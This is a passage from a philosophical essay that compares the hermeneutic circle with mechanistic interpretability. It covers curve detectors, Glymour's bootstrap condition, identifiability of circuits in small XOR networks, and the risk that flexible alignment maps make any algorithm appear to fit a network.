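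The sixth argument is that the curve detectors feed into neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature in the next layers. We would expect this of neurons that detect curves, but it would be odd for neurons that detect, say, fur.

Both arguments rely on labels for other neurons, such as the "early curve detectors", but the team could stop the regress. *Curve Detectors* points out that the neurons are only a few layers deep, so researchers can follow every path back to the input. The first layer's weights apply directly to pixels, so researchers can interpret them without labelling any earlier neurons. The early thermometer makers had no such foundation, and researchers studying a middle-layer feature in a language model have a much longer path to follow.

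The seventh argument is a reconstruction. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of a new network by hand, following their explanation of how the original detects curves. Olah's talk describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. When tested on drawn curves, the artificial neurons approximated the original ones across a range of radii and orientations.

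If the explanation had left out an essential step, the artificial neurons should have failed to detect curves. The reconstruction shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but not that the original network uses exactly the same algorithm. The original network's weights are evidence that it uses a similar one. A match on drawn curves can't rule out that the original neurons also respond to other things in photographs, and Olah and colleagues allow for rare secondary cases of this kind.

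*Curve Detectors* concludes that if every perspective on a neuron "shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big". This is a good argument when the perspectives could have disagreed, as they could have in the test with angles. But the case is better evidence that the label is accurate than that the circle corrects bad guesses. Most of the progress was what Chang calls enrichment, since the team writes that it understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, then spent months on details it had expected to take a week.

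The same work contains clearer examples of correction. A neuron in a later layer, 4a:406, appeared to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was detecting the tops of cups and pans viewed from an angle, so the team decided that it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. The new label explained the responses at the other two angles and suited the layer, which is the first to represent three-dimensional shapes. The team calls this a judgement call and an example of how interpretability can be subjective.

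### A network has no author

One objection is that Gadamer's presumption of coherence makes sense for texts because people write them to be understood. Nobody wrote the weights of InceptionV1, and its training rewarded it for classifying images, with no explicit incentive to form neurons that people can interpret. A researcher who presumes coherence may therefore find a meaning where there is none. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation shows it responding to whiskers, furry legs and shiny cars separately, rather than to something subtle that they have in common.

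Gadamer gives a partial answer. He writes that in ordinary conversation we relate what somebody says to the subject and to our own opinions, rather than to the speaker as an individual. Interrogating a suspect is an exception. On this account, a reader can presume that a text is coherent without reconstructing its author's mind. But a text still contains statements about a subject, unlike a set of weights.

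A better reply replaces the author with the training process. Training adjusts the weights jointly to reduce the network's errors, so we should expect many of them to work together on the task. Biologists make a similar assumption when they ask what an organ does, without supposing that anybody designed it. Researchers therefore have a reason to look for organisation in the network, though not to expect each neuron to represent one human concept.

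In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by their windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This looks incoherent if we read one neuron at a time, but it makes sense as superposition, since cars and dogs rarely appear together and later layers can still tell them apart. This gave researchers a reason to stop treating the neuron as the basic part and look for directions that combine several neurons. The presumption of coherence was useful in the way Gadamer describes, because its failure changed the researchers' idea of what the parts were.

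How much organisation people can recognise therefore has to be determined for each network. In his talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with around 80% coverage in the early layers. He added that some models trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features. The curve detectors come from InceptionV1's early layers, where the presumption worked best.

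Researchers can also make a circuit coherent by choosing which parts to keep. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* examines models trained to have few connections, using an algorithm that prunes everything that seems unnecessary for a task to leave a circuit. The results suggest that components can serve different functions in the pruned circuit than in the original model. The circuits can also behave very differently from the model on inputs slightly different from those used for pruning. A researcher who judged such a circuit only by how well its parts fit together could mistake an effect of the pruning for the way the model works.

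## The view that the circle is ordinary hypothesis testing

On a second view, interpretation involves no special circle. An interpretation is a hypothesis, and we judge it by testing what follows from it, as we would a claim in physics. A researcher may take a label from the circuit, a hunch or a language model, as long as the label leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false. This standard is stricter than the coherence that Gadamer's reader looks for, because a reading can be coherent without predicting anything new.

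### The Stranger in *Peer Gynt*

The philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal argued for this view in a 1979 paper on hermeneutics and the hypothetico-deductive method. The method is to put forward a hypothesis, deduce consequences from it and compare them with experience. Føllesdal claimed that hermeneutics uses the same method on meaningful material, such as texts, artworks and actions. If he is right, Dilthey's contrast between understanding and causal explanation isn't a difference in method.

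Ring, in *Ist hypothetisch-deduktive Methodik für geisteswissenschaftliches Interpretieren anwendbar?*, sets out the logic. A hypothesis H yields no consequences on its own, so the interpreter adds further assumptions A and derives a consequence K:

if H and A are true, then K is true

If K is false, H and A can't all be true. If K is true, this supports H but doesn't prove it, since other hypotheses may also lead to K.

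Føllesdal's example comes from Ibsen's play *Peer Gynt*. Peer is sailing home to Norway through a storm when a fellow passenger appears beside him, talks to him and vanishes. The ship capsizes, Peer clings to an upturned boat, and the passenger reappears in the water. As Lagger explains in *Operiert die Hermeneutik des 19. Jahrhunderts tatsächlich hypothetisch-deduktiv?*, Føllesdal calls this figure the Stranger and treats five existing readings of him as rival hypotheses: that he is anxiety, death, Ibsen himself, the devil or Lord Byron.

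Each reading of the Stranger leads us to expect certain details in the play. If he is anxiety, he should have something to do with fear, and in the water he asks Peer whether he has ever felt real dread. If he is Ibsen, he might know things that only the author could know, and he assures Peer that nobody dies in the middle of the fifth act. If he is the devil, we would expect him to want Peer's soul, but he asks for Peer's corpse. A critic who favours the devil reading could reply that the Stranger is joking, but would need a reason to think so.

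Føllesdal cares more about how specifically passages fit a reading than about how many fit it. The question about dread fits anxiety closely, whereas a sinister manner would fit death, the devil and many other figures. He also asks whether the passages form a coherent picture and whether anything elsewhere in the play counts against it. According to Ring, Føllesdal and his co-authors Lars Walløe and Jon Elster also check whether an interpreter has grounds for the extra assumptions or added them only to rescue the hypothesis. More than one reading can pass these tests. Føllesdal thinks several readings of the Stranger are equally plausible and that Ibsen may have meant to leave the matter open.

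Føllesdal agrees that interpreters go back and forth between part and whole until the two are in balance, a state the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. He counts this as a case of hypothesis testing. Reaching equilibrium shows only that the interpretation has settled. Reasons to think it is correct have to come from the extra demands, such as specific fit and no rescuing assumptions.

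He does see one important difference between the humanities and the natural sciences, which is that scientists can collect unlimited data from nature, while critics have only what is in the text. Two critics who disagree about the Stranger can't obtain a third scene with him in it, so they have to compare their readings for simplicity, completeness and specificity. A neural network is more like nature in this respect, because a researcher can type in a new prompt, such as "The National Dairy Auction Group (N", and get data that nobody had when the labels were chosen. The method may therefore work better for circuits than for Ibsen's plays.

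Many critics reject hypothesis testing as a method for interpreting literature. E. D. Hirsch warned that readings confirm themselves, but he still held that the hypothetico-deductive process is fundamental to both the sciences and the humanities. *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* accuses him of simply assuming that genuine knowledge must be scientific. This objection is weaker for a neural network than for a poem, because a network is a causal mechanism that researchers can experiment on.

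### A poem and a quasar

The philosopher of science Wolfgang Stegmüller, also writing in 1979, thought that people used the phrase "hermeneutic circle" for several different problems. As Mantzavinos reports in *What Kind of Problem is the Hermeneutic Circle?* (2009), he complained that hermeneutic writers relied on metaphors, used the word "understanding" ambiguously and never analysed examples. Stegmüller distinguished six problems:

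- interpreting a text in one's own language;
- interpreting a text in a foreign language;
- measuring a quantity by a method that presupposes the theory in question;
- studying the past from one's own position in history;
- confirming a hypothesis when its rivals also seem to fit the evidence;
- separating the facts from background knowledge.

None of these is logically circular, and several also arise in the natural sciences. Early thermometer makers, for example, faced the measurement problem.

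One of the two cases Stegmüller used to illustrate the problem of facts and background knowledge is a medieval German song by Walther von der Vogelweide, "Nemt, frowe, disen kranz" ("Take this wreath, lady"), in which a man offers a girl a wreath and turns out to have been dreaming. *Lied von der Traumliebe*, an addendum to Stegmüller's paper, discusses three readings of the song and whether critics face a real dilemma or the evidence refutes some of the readings.

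The order of the stanzas shows why this is hard to decide. A critic might cite that order as evidence that the dream begins early in the song, but editors disagree about the order. If an editor chose it because it made the best story, the critic is treating the editor's interpretation as fact. Similarly, a critic may treat it as common knowledge that picking flowers stood for lovemaking, while an opponent regards this as part of the disputed reading.

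The other case is the quasar 3C 273. *Quasar 3C273* explains that the name means object 273 in the third Cambridge catalogue of radio sources. The quasar looks like a star, but its spectrum contained bright lines that astronomers couldn't at first identify. In 1963, Maarten Schmidt recognised several of them as the familiar lines of hydrogen, shifted towards longer wavelengths by about 16%.

Here the division seems clear: the measured wavelengths are the facts, the hydrogen pattern is background knowledge from the laboratory, and the shift is the hypothesis. But an astronomer who then argues that the quasar is very distant treats the shift as a fact and needs a theory connecting it to distance. Someone who thinks a strong gravitational field caused the shift won't accept the argument. So astronomers also have to decide what to take as given for each hypothesis. According to Mantzavinos, Stegmüller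 thinks that only critical discussion among specialists can settle this in either field. Astronomers have an easier time because people who disagree about the quasar's distance can still agree about its spectrum.

Circuit analysis has both kinds of statement. "This feature receives an input of 0.107 from those three features" is a fact about an attribution graph. "This feature receives input from 'say D_'" contains a label, though it sounds equally factual. A researcher who uses the second statement as evidence is like the critic who cites the order of the stanzas.

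### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

Føllesdal and Stegmüller think the circle's problems arise in testing interpretations. Mantzavinos thinks the problem of part and whole arises earlier, while an interpreter is still forming a hypothesis. He first rejects Heidegger's claim that the circle belongs to the structure of human existence, which he considers a poetic description with no argument that anyone could assess. He also denies that the circle is a logical fault, since the interpreter neither assumes what they are trying to prove nor defines a word in terms of itself.

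Mantzavinos concludes that the circle is a psychological process, which scientists can study like any other. Practised readers understand most sentences automatically. When that fails, they search for a meaning, using sounds, grammar, word meanings and context together. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter, for example, tracked readers' eye movements and found longer pauses at unfamiliar words and at the ends of the phrases that contained them. Mantzavinos says that his argument doesn't depend on any particular theory of reading, because even a wrong theory would be an empirical one.

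On this account, researchers come up with an explanation by going back and forth between labels and a graph, then use a separate test to decide whether to believe it. This account treats the harmful circularity described earlier, in which a label rests only on the explanation it supports, as the ordinary mistake of counting one observation twice, which a chemist could also make.

Mantzavinos also uses Herbert Simon's work on expertise, which found that a chess master can propose a good move within five to ten seconds by recognising familiar patterns. An experienced researcher may recognise a "say DAG" feature just as quickly. But a researcher who never tests a label doesn't get the feedback that chess players get from seeing whether their moves work. Quick recognition is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but it is weak evidence for them on its own.

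### Glymour's bootstrap condition

The simple version of hypothesis testing counts evidence as support for too many claims, a flaw that matters a great deal for circuits. Mantzavinos's later encyclopedia entry on hermeneutics describes the problem. Suppose evidence E supports a hypothesis H because H predicts E. If X is any unrelated claim compatible with H, then "H and X" also predicts E, so E seems to support "H and X" as well.

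A circuit explanation combines many labels. If the label "Digital" correctly predicts that a feature will be active on "Digital Camera", the whole explanation gets credit, including labels that played no part in the prediction. The entry relies on critical discussion among interpreters to keep those labels from getting credit. It also describes Oliver Scholz's proposal to accept whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence, but objects that people disagree about what makes an explanation the best.

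The American philosopher Clark Glymour gave a more exact answer in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). He asked which part of a theory the data actually test. On his account, one part may help to test another, which is why he calls the process bootstrapping. In simplified form, data support a hypothesis H relative to a theory T if:

1. the data, together with T, allow us to work out the value of every quantity in H;
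2. those values agree with H;
3. other possible data, treated in the same way, would have given values that disagree with H.

The third condition excludes the idle labels. It also separates acceptable uses of a theory in its own test from circular ones, as the quasar illustrates. Let H be the claim that one factor stretches all the lines, and let T be the identification of each line with a specific hydrogen line. Dividing each wavelength Schmidt measured by the corresponding laboratory wavelength gives the factor for that line (wavelengths are in nanometres).

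| Hydrogen line | Laboratory | Quasar | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-beta | 486.1 | 563.2 | 1.159 |
| H-gamma | 434.0 | 503.2 | 1.159 |
| H-delta | 410.2 | 475.3 | 1.159 |
| H-epsilon | 397.0 | 459.5 | 1.157 |

To calculate any of these factors, we have to assume that the lines come from hydrogen, which is part of Schmidt's proposal. But the assumption doesn't force the four factors to agree, and they would probably have differed if the lines had come from something else. With only one line there would be no test, because any wavelength divided by 486.1 gives some factor.

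### A circuit of two features

The same condition applies to labels. In a small hypothetical circuit, feature A, which is active on the word "bank", feeds into a later feature B. A researcher labels A "bank that holds money" because it is active in sentences such as "The bank approved the loan" and inactive in sentences about rivers. She labels B "about money" because it promotes tokens such as "cash" and "loan".

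She now wants to test B's label on ambiguous sentences. She can't tell from the words how the model has interpreted "bank", so she uses A to find out. If A is active, its label implies that the model has taken the word to mean a place for money, and B should be active too. All the numbers are invented.

| Sentence | Activity of A | Meaning of "bank", from A's label | B should be | Activity of B |
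|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He left the float at the bank" | 0 | river | inactive | 0 |
| "She waited near the bank" | 3.2 | money | active | 2.1 |
| "They walked to the bank" | 2.7 | money | active | 1.8 |
| "The bank was busy that day" | 0 | river | inactive | 0 |

A's label helps to test B's label, and the condition holds. B could have been active or inactive on each of the four sentences, and only one of the 16 possible patterns fits the prediction.

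Now suppose B promotes no recognisable group of tokens and A's passages have no clear theme. The researcher labels B "about money" because it receives input from A, and she labels A "bank that holds money" because it feeds into B. To find out how the model has interpreted "bank" in a new sentence, she looks at B and writes "money" if it is active or "river" if it is inactive. She then checks the sentences she marked "money" and finds that B is active in all of them.

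She again gets four matches out of four, but any of the 16 patterns would have given her the same result. If B had been inactive on "She waited near the bank", she would have written "river" and still recorded a match. The matches don't support B's label because no pattern could have counted against it.

A label can meet the condition and still be wrong. In the first version, A might really respond to banks in towns and B to town life in general, including its shops and cash machines. The errors in the two labels would cancel out, and the table would look the same. Glymour gave this as a reason to want varied evidence, since errors that cancel out in one test are less likely to do so in another. Here the researcher could try a sentence about a loan between two farmers, which involves money but neither a bank nor a town.

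### What the view asks of circuit analysis

On this view, a label must predict something the researcher did not use in choosing it. If she chose the label by reading the feature's top passages, she needs other passages to test it. If she chose it by looking at the feature's neighbours, she can't cite the same edges as confirmation. And if she changes "about money" to "about money, except in questions" because the original label failed on some sentences, she can't count those sentences as evidence for the new label.

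Some existing practice meets this standard. The automated procedure described earlier scores a label on fragments of text that the labelling model didn't see, though this tests only whether the label predicts when the feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues treat what they read in an attribution graph as hypotheses to check in the original model. Published explanations can hide how much testing took place. Ring notes that Føllesdal and his co-authors saw this in the humanities, where writers often present only their final interpretation and leave out the rivals that also seemed to fit. A diagram of a finished circuit likewise shows only the explanation that the researchers settled on.

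New prompts help for a reason that David-Hillel Ruben gives in *Going in Circles*, a reply to Mantzavinos. If *a* explains *b*, *b* explains *c* and *c* explains *a*, and if explanation is transitive, then *a* explains itself, which is absurd. But the same concepts can be reused without this result, as long as they apply to new things each time. A researcher who applies her labels to a new prompt is using old concepts to explain a new fact, but if she keeps rereading one graph, she reuses the facts as well as the concepts.

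Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a similar standard for interpretability in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compare the field to a natural science, in which researchers make conjectures and try to refute them, and they require its explanations to be falsifiable. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activity at each layer.

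Explanatory faithfulness gives researchers many more predictions to check. An explanation that correctly predicts the answer "DAG" has passed one test, but it also implies what should happen in earlier layers, and any of those predictions could be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt three conditions from Harding for saying that some activity represents a property:

- **Information.** The activity is correlated with the property strongly enough that a simple classifier can detect the property from it.
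- **Use.** Removing that information makes the model worse at the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** Inserting the information where it doesn't belong makes the model more likely to act as if the property were present.

A label such as "about money" therefore implies at least three claims, any of which could be false. Testing the label only on passages leaves two of them unchecked.

### When the data depend on the interpretation

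The view assumes that researchers can compare a hypothesis with data, but their interpretation may already have shaped the data. Lagger compares this problem to looking through tinted glass, where a different glass would give different colours. Føllesdal replies that interpreters should state their background theories and test those too. Stegmüller replies that specialists should agree on the facts, but this reply is weaker because the specialists may all share the same mistaken assumption.

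Ayonrinde and Jaburi show how the problem arises with sparse autoencoders. Using them means assuming that features are active only rarely and combine by addition, even though the method appears to find features without human guidance. Some designs also rely on the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. If these assumptions are wrong, a feature may be partly a product of the method, and its activity won't be a neutral fact about the model.

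Some data depend on interpretation more than others. Researchers can record the model's next token without labelling anything inside it, but the edges between supernodes depend on how someone grouped the features. Whether a passage is "about money" depends on how a reader understands that phrase.

A defender of the view can therefore answer part of the objection. Feature B has an activity of 2.1 on "She waited near the bank" whether the researcher labels it "about money" or "town life". The transcoder that defines B relies on a theory, but that theory is not the one she is testing. Theory causes trouble when the claim being tested also determines the result, as in the second version of the example, and Glymour's third condition excludes such cases.

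Choosing what to test is a harder problem. A researcher who expects the model to distinguish money from rivers will write sentences about money and rivers. Her measurements may be accurate, but she will have no reason to try the two farmers, so she will never consider "town life". This weakens Mantzavinos's separation between forming a hypothesis and testing it, because the hypothesis a researcher forms affects which tests she runs. Testing the consequences deduced from a hypothesis can show that it is wrong, but it can't supply an alternative that nobody has thought of.

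A failed prediction also leaves the researcher to choose which assumption to give up. If B had been inactive on "She waited near the bank", at least one of her assumptions would have been false, but she couldn't identify it by logic alone. She could give up B's label, give up A's, or keep both and blame the transcoder. To apply Føllesdal's check on rescuing assumptions, she can measure how badly the transcoder reproduces the model's activity on that sentence. If the error is no larger than on the other three sentences, she has no grounds for blaming the transcoder.

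## The view that the process can confirm almost any first guess

A researcher can compare a label only with alternatives she has thought of, and her first guess affects which ones she thinks of. The literary critic E. D. Hirsch raises a more serious problem in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), where he argues that a reader's guess about what kind of text they are reading shapes how they read each detail, so the details then seem to confirm the guess. If this also happens in circuit analysis, going back and forth between labels and explanations could make a researcher more confident without making her more likely to be right.

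### Hirsch on self-confirming readings

Hirsch uses "genre" to mean a kind of text more specific than "poem" or "novel". It is the reader's idea of the whole, which guides how they interpret the parts. Hirsch connects this with the hermeneutic circle because the reader also has to infer the genre from the parts. He discusses an experiment in which students interpreted texts without the usual contextual information. Their interpretations varied widely, and Hirsch thinks this was partly because they had no genre to guide their expectations.

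One of his examples is Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal", which ends with a dead woman "Rolled round in earth's diurnal course, / With rocks, and stones, and trees". The critic Cleanth Brooks finds the ending horrifying because the woman is now as inert as the stones. F. W. Bateson finds it consoling because she has become part of the life of nature. Each critic can cite the stones as evidence, since readers will see them as lifeless or alive depending on whether they expect grief or consolation.

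Hirsch's remedy is to compare rival readings instead of collecting support for one. The critic looks for evidence, including evidence from outside the poem, that is more likely if one reading is right than if the other is. Hirsch thinks Bateson's reading is more probable because Wordsworth at that time regarded even rocks and stones as alive. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on how anyone reads the last two lines. The conclusion is still only probable, but critics can make it more reliable by comparing the poem with a narrower class, such as Wordsworth's other poems from the same years rather than English elegies in general.

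*Sense and Sensibility*, a review of Hirsch's book, objects that Hirsch separates the intuitive guess from the logical weighing of evidence but seems unwilling to notice that the guess always influences the weighing.

Hirsch also needs an object that a correct reading describes, and he takes it to be the author's meaning. *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* argues that he devised this object to suit his needs and likens it to a Platonic Form. Circuit researchers may be making a similar assumption when they write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one.

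### Counting the same evidence twice

The simplest way to become too confident is to count the same evidence more than once. The rule for updating on evidence is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one label is right than if its rival is. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a researcher thinks the labels "second letter is A" and "technical organisation" are equally likely. She reads the feature's top passages, which are four times more probable if the feature tracks the second letter. She should now be 80% confident in that label.

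She then writes a circuit explanation that includes the label, sees that it makes sense, and counts this as new support of the same strength. Next she uses the explanation to label a neighbouring feature, and cites that label as support for the first label.

| What she has counted | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The passages | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The passages again, through the circuit explanation | 16 to 1 | 94% |
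| The passages a third time, through the neighbour's label | 64 to 1 | 98% |

She has learned nothing since reading the passages, so her confidence should still be 80%. If she labelled 100 features on evidence of this strength, about 20 of the labels would be wrong, but she would expect only one or two mistakes.

The circuit can still provide evidence. Its strength depends on how much more probable a researcher's observations of the circuit are under one label than under the other, given the passages she has already read. If both labels predict the feature's inputs and outputs equally well, observing them shouldn't change her confidence.

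Hirsch's problem can arise even if nobody counts anything twice. Suppose two researchers read three passages that are equally probable under both labels, but each thinks every passage favours their own label by 4 to 1. Each ends up 98% confident in their own label, even though the two labels are incompatible. Hirsch's remedy would help because each researcher would have to ask how probable the passages are under the other label.

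### Many explanations of one small network

A researcher could avoid both mistakes and still face several explanations that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the criteria used in circuit analysis lead to only one explanation, a property they call identifiability, borrowing the term from statistics. They found no work on circuits that explicitly assumes identifiability, but many papers that are worded as if it holds.

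The team trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. They searched for explanations in two ways.

Starting from the circuit, the team listed every possible one, tested each with the rest of the network removed, and kept only those that made no errors. They then went through each of these layer by layer and assigned every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR. To assign a gate, they chose a threshold, read activity above it as 1 and below it as 0, and checked that the result matched the gate for every combination of values the neuron could receive.

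The team first wrote down an algorithm with intermediate steps, then searched for neurons that could carry them out. To test each match, they replaced the chosen neurons' activity with their activity on a different input, made the same swap in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. The share of cases in which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, and the team required 100%.

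In the main example, the circuit search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The search that started from the algorithm tested only two candidates and found 159 ways to place them in the network, with perfect placements for both. The circuit search didn't count trivial differences, such as swapping the names 0 and 1, as separate interpretations. It also left out interpretations in which several neurons share one gate, so the real total is higher.

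An appendix shows how one neuron can have two labels. It describes another XOR network, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Depending on where one puts the threshold, the first hidden neuron is either a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1) or a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are 0), and each label appears in 12 of the interpretations.

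| Inputs that are 1 | Activity of the neuron | Threshold at −0.003 | Threshold at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | between the thresholds | 1 | 0 |
| Both | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting label | | NAND | NOR |

A researcher would find a NAND gate or a NOR gate in this neuron, whichever they expected. The two labels are less incompatible than they look, because both roughly summarize how the neuron becomes less active as more inputs are switched on. Someone who reported all three levels of activity wouldn't have to choose between them. Some of the 114,230 interpretations therefore differ only in where the thresholds are, which makes the total less alarming, but these interpretations still lead to different accounts of how the network computes XOR.

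The criteria also ruled out many explanations. The team listed 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth might implement, and only four had a valid placement in this network. Most first guesses about the algorithm would therefore have failed. This is evidence against the claim that the process can confirm almost any guess, at least when researchers have to match an algorithm's steps to neurons.

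The team then repeated the search in many networks of different sizes. These are the median numbers of explanations, leaving out networks in which they found none:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Starting from the circuit | Starting from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Three changes to the training did not come close to leaving a single explanation. Training a network to compute more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates made no significant difference. Training it to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

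### Unrestricted mappings

Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to particular neurons. A network may instead spread a concept over a whole layer, so researchers often use an alignment map, a function that translates the layer's activity into a new set of variables. They train the map until interventions on these variables have the effects that the algorithm predicts. This resembles an automated version of the circle, because the training chooses the meaning of the network's activity according to how well it makes the explanation work. (The comparison is not one that the researchers make.)

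Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task can then be made to fit any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs.** One could number all the possible inputs, as one can with texts of finite length.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
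- **Reachable outputs.** In every layer, there is some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- **Enough neurons.** The network has neurons for all the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

The proof works because a sufficiently complicated map can act as a codebook. Suppose the algorithm includes the step "are the first two shapes the same?" Each pattern of activity comes from only one input, so the codebook can list each pattern with its answer, "yes" or "no", even if the network never compares the shapes. When a researcher changes a "yes" to a "no", the codebook selects a pattern that produces the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. The algorithm then fits the network only because the codebook contains the comparison that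 the network lacks.

Sutter and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so they tested this, first on a network that receives two pairs of items and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, which in these experiments could only rotate or reflect the layer's coordinates, the algorithms that compare the items pair by pair fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with flexible non-linear maps the same algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer. An untrained network with random weights also reached more than 80% accuracy under interventions.

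The team then tried language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a flexible map, the algorithm fitted the untrained versions of all the models perfectly. It also fitted the smaller models, though less well once they were fully trained.

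This is strong evidence that a perfect score can come from the map instead of the network. But the experiments don't show that every algorithm will fit in practice. One algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first item before doing everything else, scored about 50% with every kind of map. The team thinks their map was not powerful enough. In the language task, the maps worked on new sentences but failed on sentences with names that were not in the training data.

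Researchers therefore face the dilemma in the paper's title. They learn almost nothing from a good fit if they allow any map, but if they allow only linear maps, they assume something about how networks store concepts, which is part of what they want to find out.

### Possible replies

The most direct reply is to restrict which mappings between an algorithm and a system are allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of mappings. The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, had already argued that simple theories of implementation make it trivial to claim that a system implements a computation.

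There are reasons to prefer linear maps. If a linear map can extract a concept from a layer, later layers can probably extract it easily too. In the matching task, Geiger's group found that a rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm. Some small networks store information non-linearly, but as of 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model shown to represent a causal variable that way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear maps can stretch the activity, but notes that more than one map between a network and an algorithm can be valid.

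Even linear maps can produce false explanations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a model in which one direction separates sentences about men from sentences about women, while an unrelated direction makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map can combine the two. Inserting the combined value from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" then makes the model favour "are" over "is". This seems to confirm that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, though it doesn't in English and shouldn't in a competent model. The team found such a combination in a billion-parameter model, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

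Their example from arithmetic is more worrying because a researcher might actually propose the explanation. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one into the tens column. The team found a two-dimensional part of the activity in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model, that seemed to represent the carry. They could change the answer from 91 to 81 by replacing this part's value with one from a sum without a carry. But when they removed the part, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as much as when they removed two random dimensions. The model apparently didn't need it, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A subject's grammatical number, which does determine the verb, produced a visibly different pattern, so researchers may be able to detect some false features by examining them more closely.

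Researchers could also prefer simpler explanations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map fitted the algorithm throughout training, but a linear map came close only as the model learned the task. The complexity of the map required therefore seems to reflect something about the network. The *Dilemma* paper calls this intuition persuasive but acknowledges that it can't justify it formally. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle the matter, because it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation for having one more node. In their experiments, choosing the simplest or sparsest candidates still left more than one.

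They suggest requiring an explanation both to account for all of the network's states and to show that the parts it leaves out have no causal role. The test with unfamiliar names shows how an extra requirement can help, since it exposed maps that had passed on familiar ones. Glymour's bootstrap condition would also exclude a map so flexible that it could fit any result. But more tests of the same kind may not be enough. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions without that agreement showing where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

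A pragmatist might accept several explanations for different purposes. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may not need to choose between two explanations that both work, as long as the two agree on every case that matters to that person. The two researchers in the acronym example can't both be right about "The National Dairy Auction Group (N", because their labels predict different activity. A useful explanation may also be false, which matters to a researcher who wants to know what the model actually does.

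### From small networks to large ones

The small networks show that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly and have a consistent interpretation without being the only circuit that does. They can't show how many explanations would fit a particular behaviour of a large language model, where listing them all is infeasible.

The results also don't give a clear trend to extrapolate to language models, which are both larger and trained on more tasks. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on more tasks had fewer. XOR is also an unusually weak test, since two binary inputs have only four combinations, apart from noise. A language model can receive an enormous variety of prompts, which gives a wrong explanation many more chances to fail, but only if researchers try varied prompts.

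Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, which they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by much smaller layers. They searched only the last part, which was still tiny, with three layers of three neurons and one output. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the first part has any valid circuit, it can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

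The work on alignment maps includes language models, with up to eight billion parameters in *Parasite Features*, but it concerns maps that researchers trained to fit a chosen algorithm. In an attribution graph, the transcoder defines the features before anyone proposes an explanation, so the features aren't trained to fit that explanation, though another transcoder might define different ones. The theorem about unrestricted maps therefore doesn't apply directly to labels such as "Digital". A researcher still chooses how to label and group the features, but a label in ordinary words is much less flexible than an arbitrary function. If she labels a feature "Digital" and it is active mainly on passages about rivers, she can't make the label fit by retraining a map.

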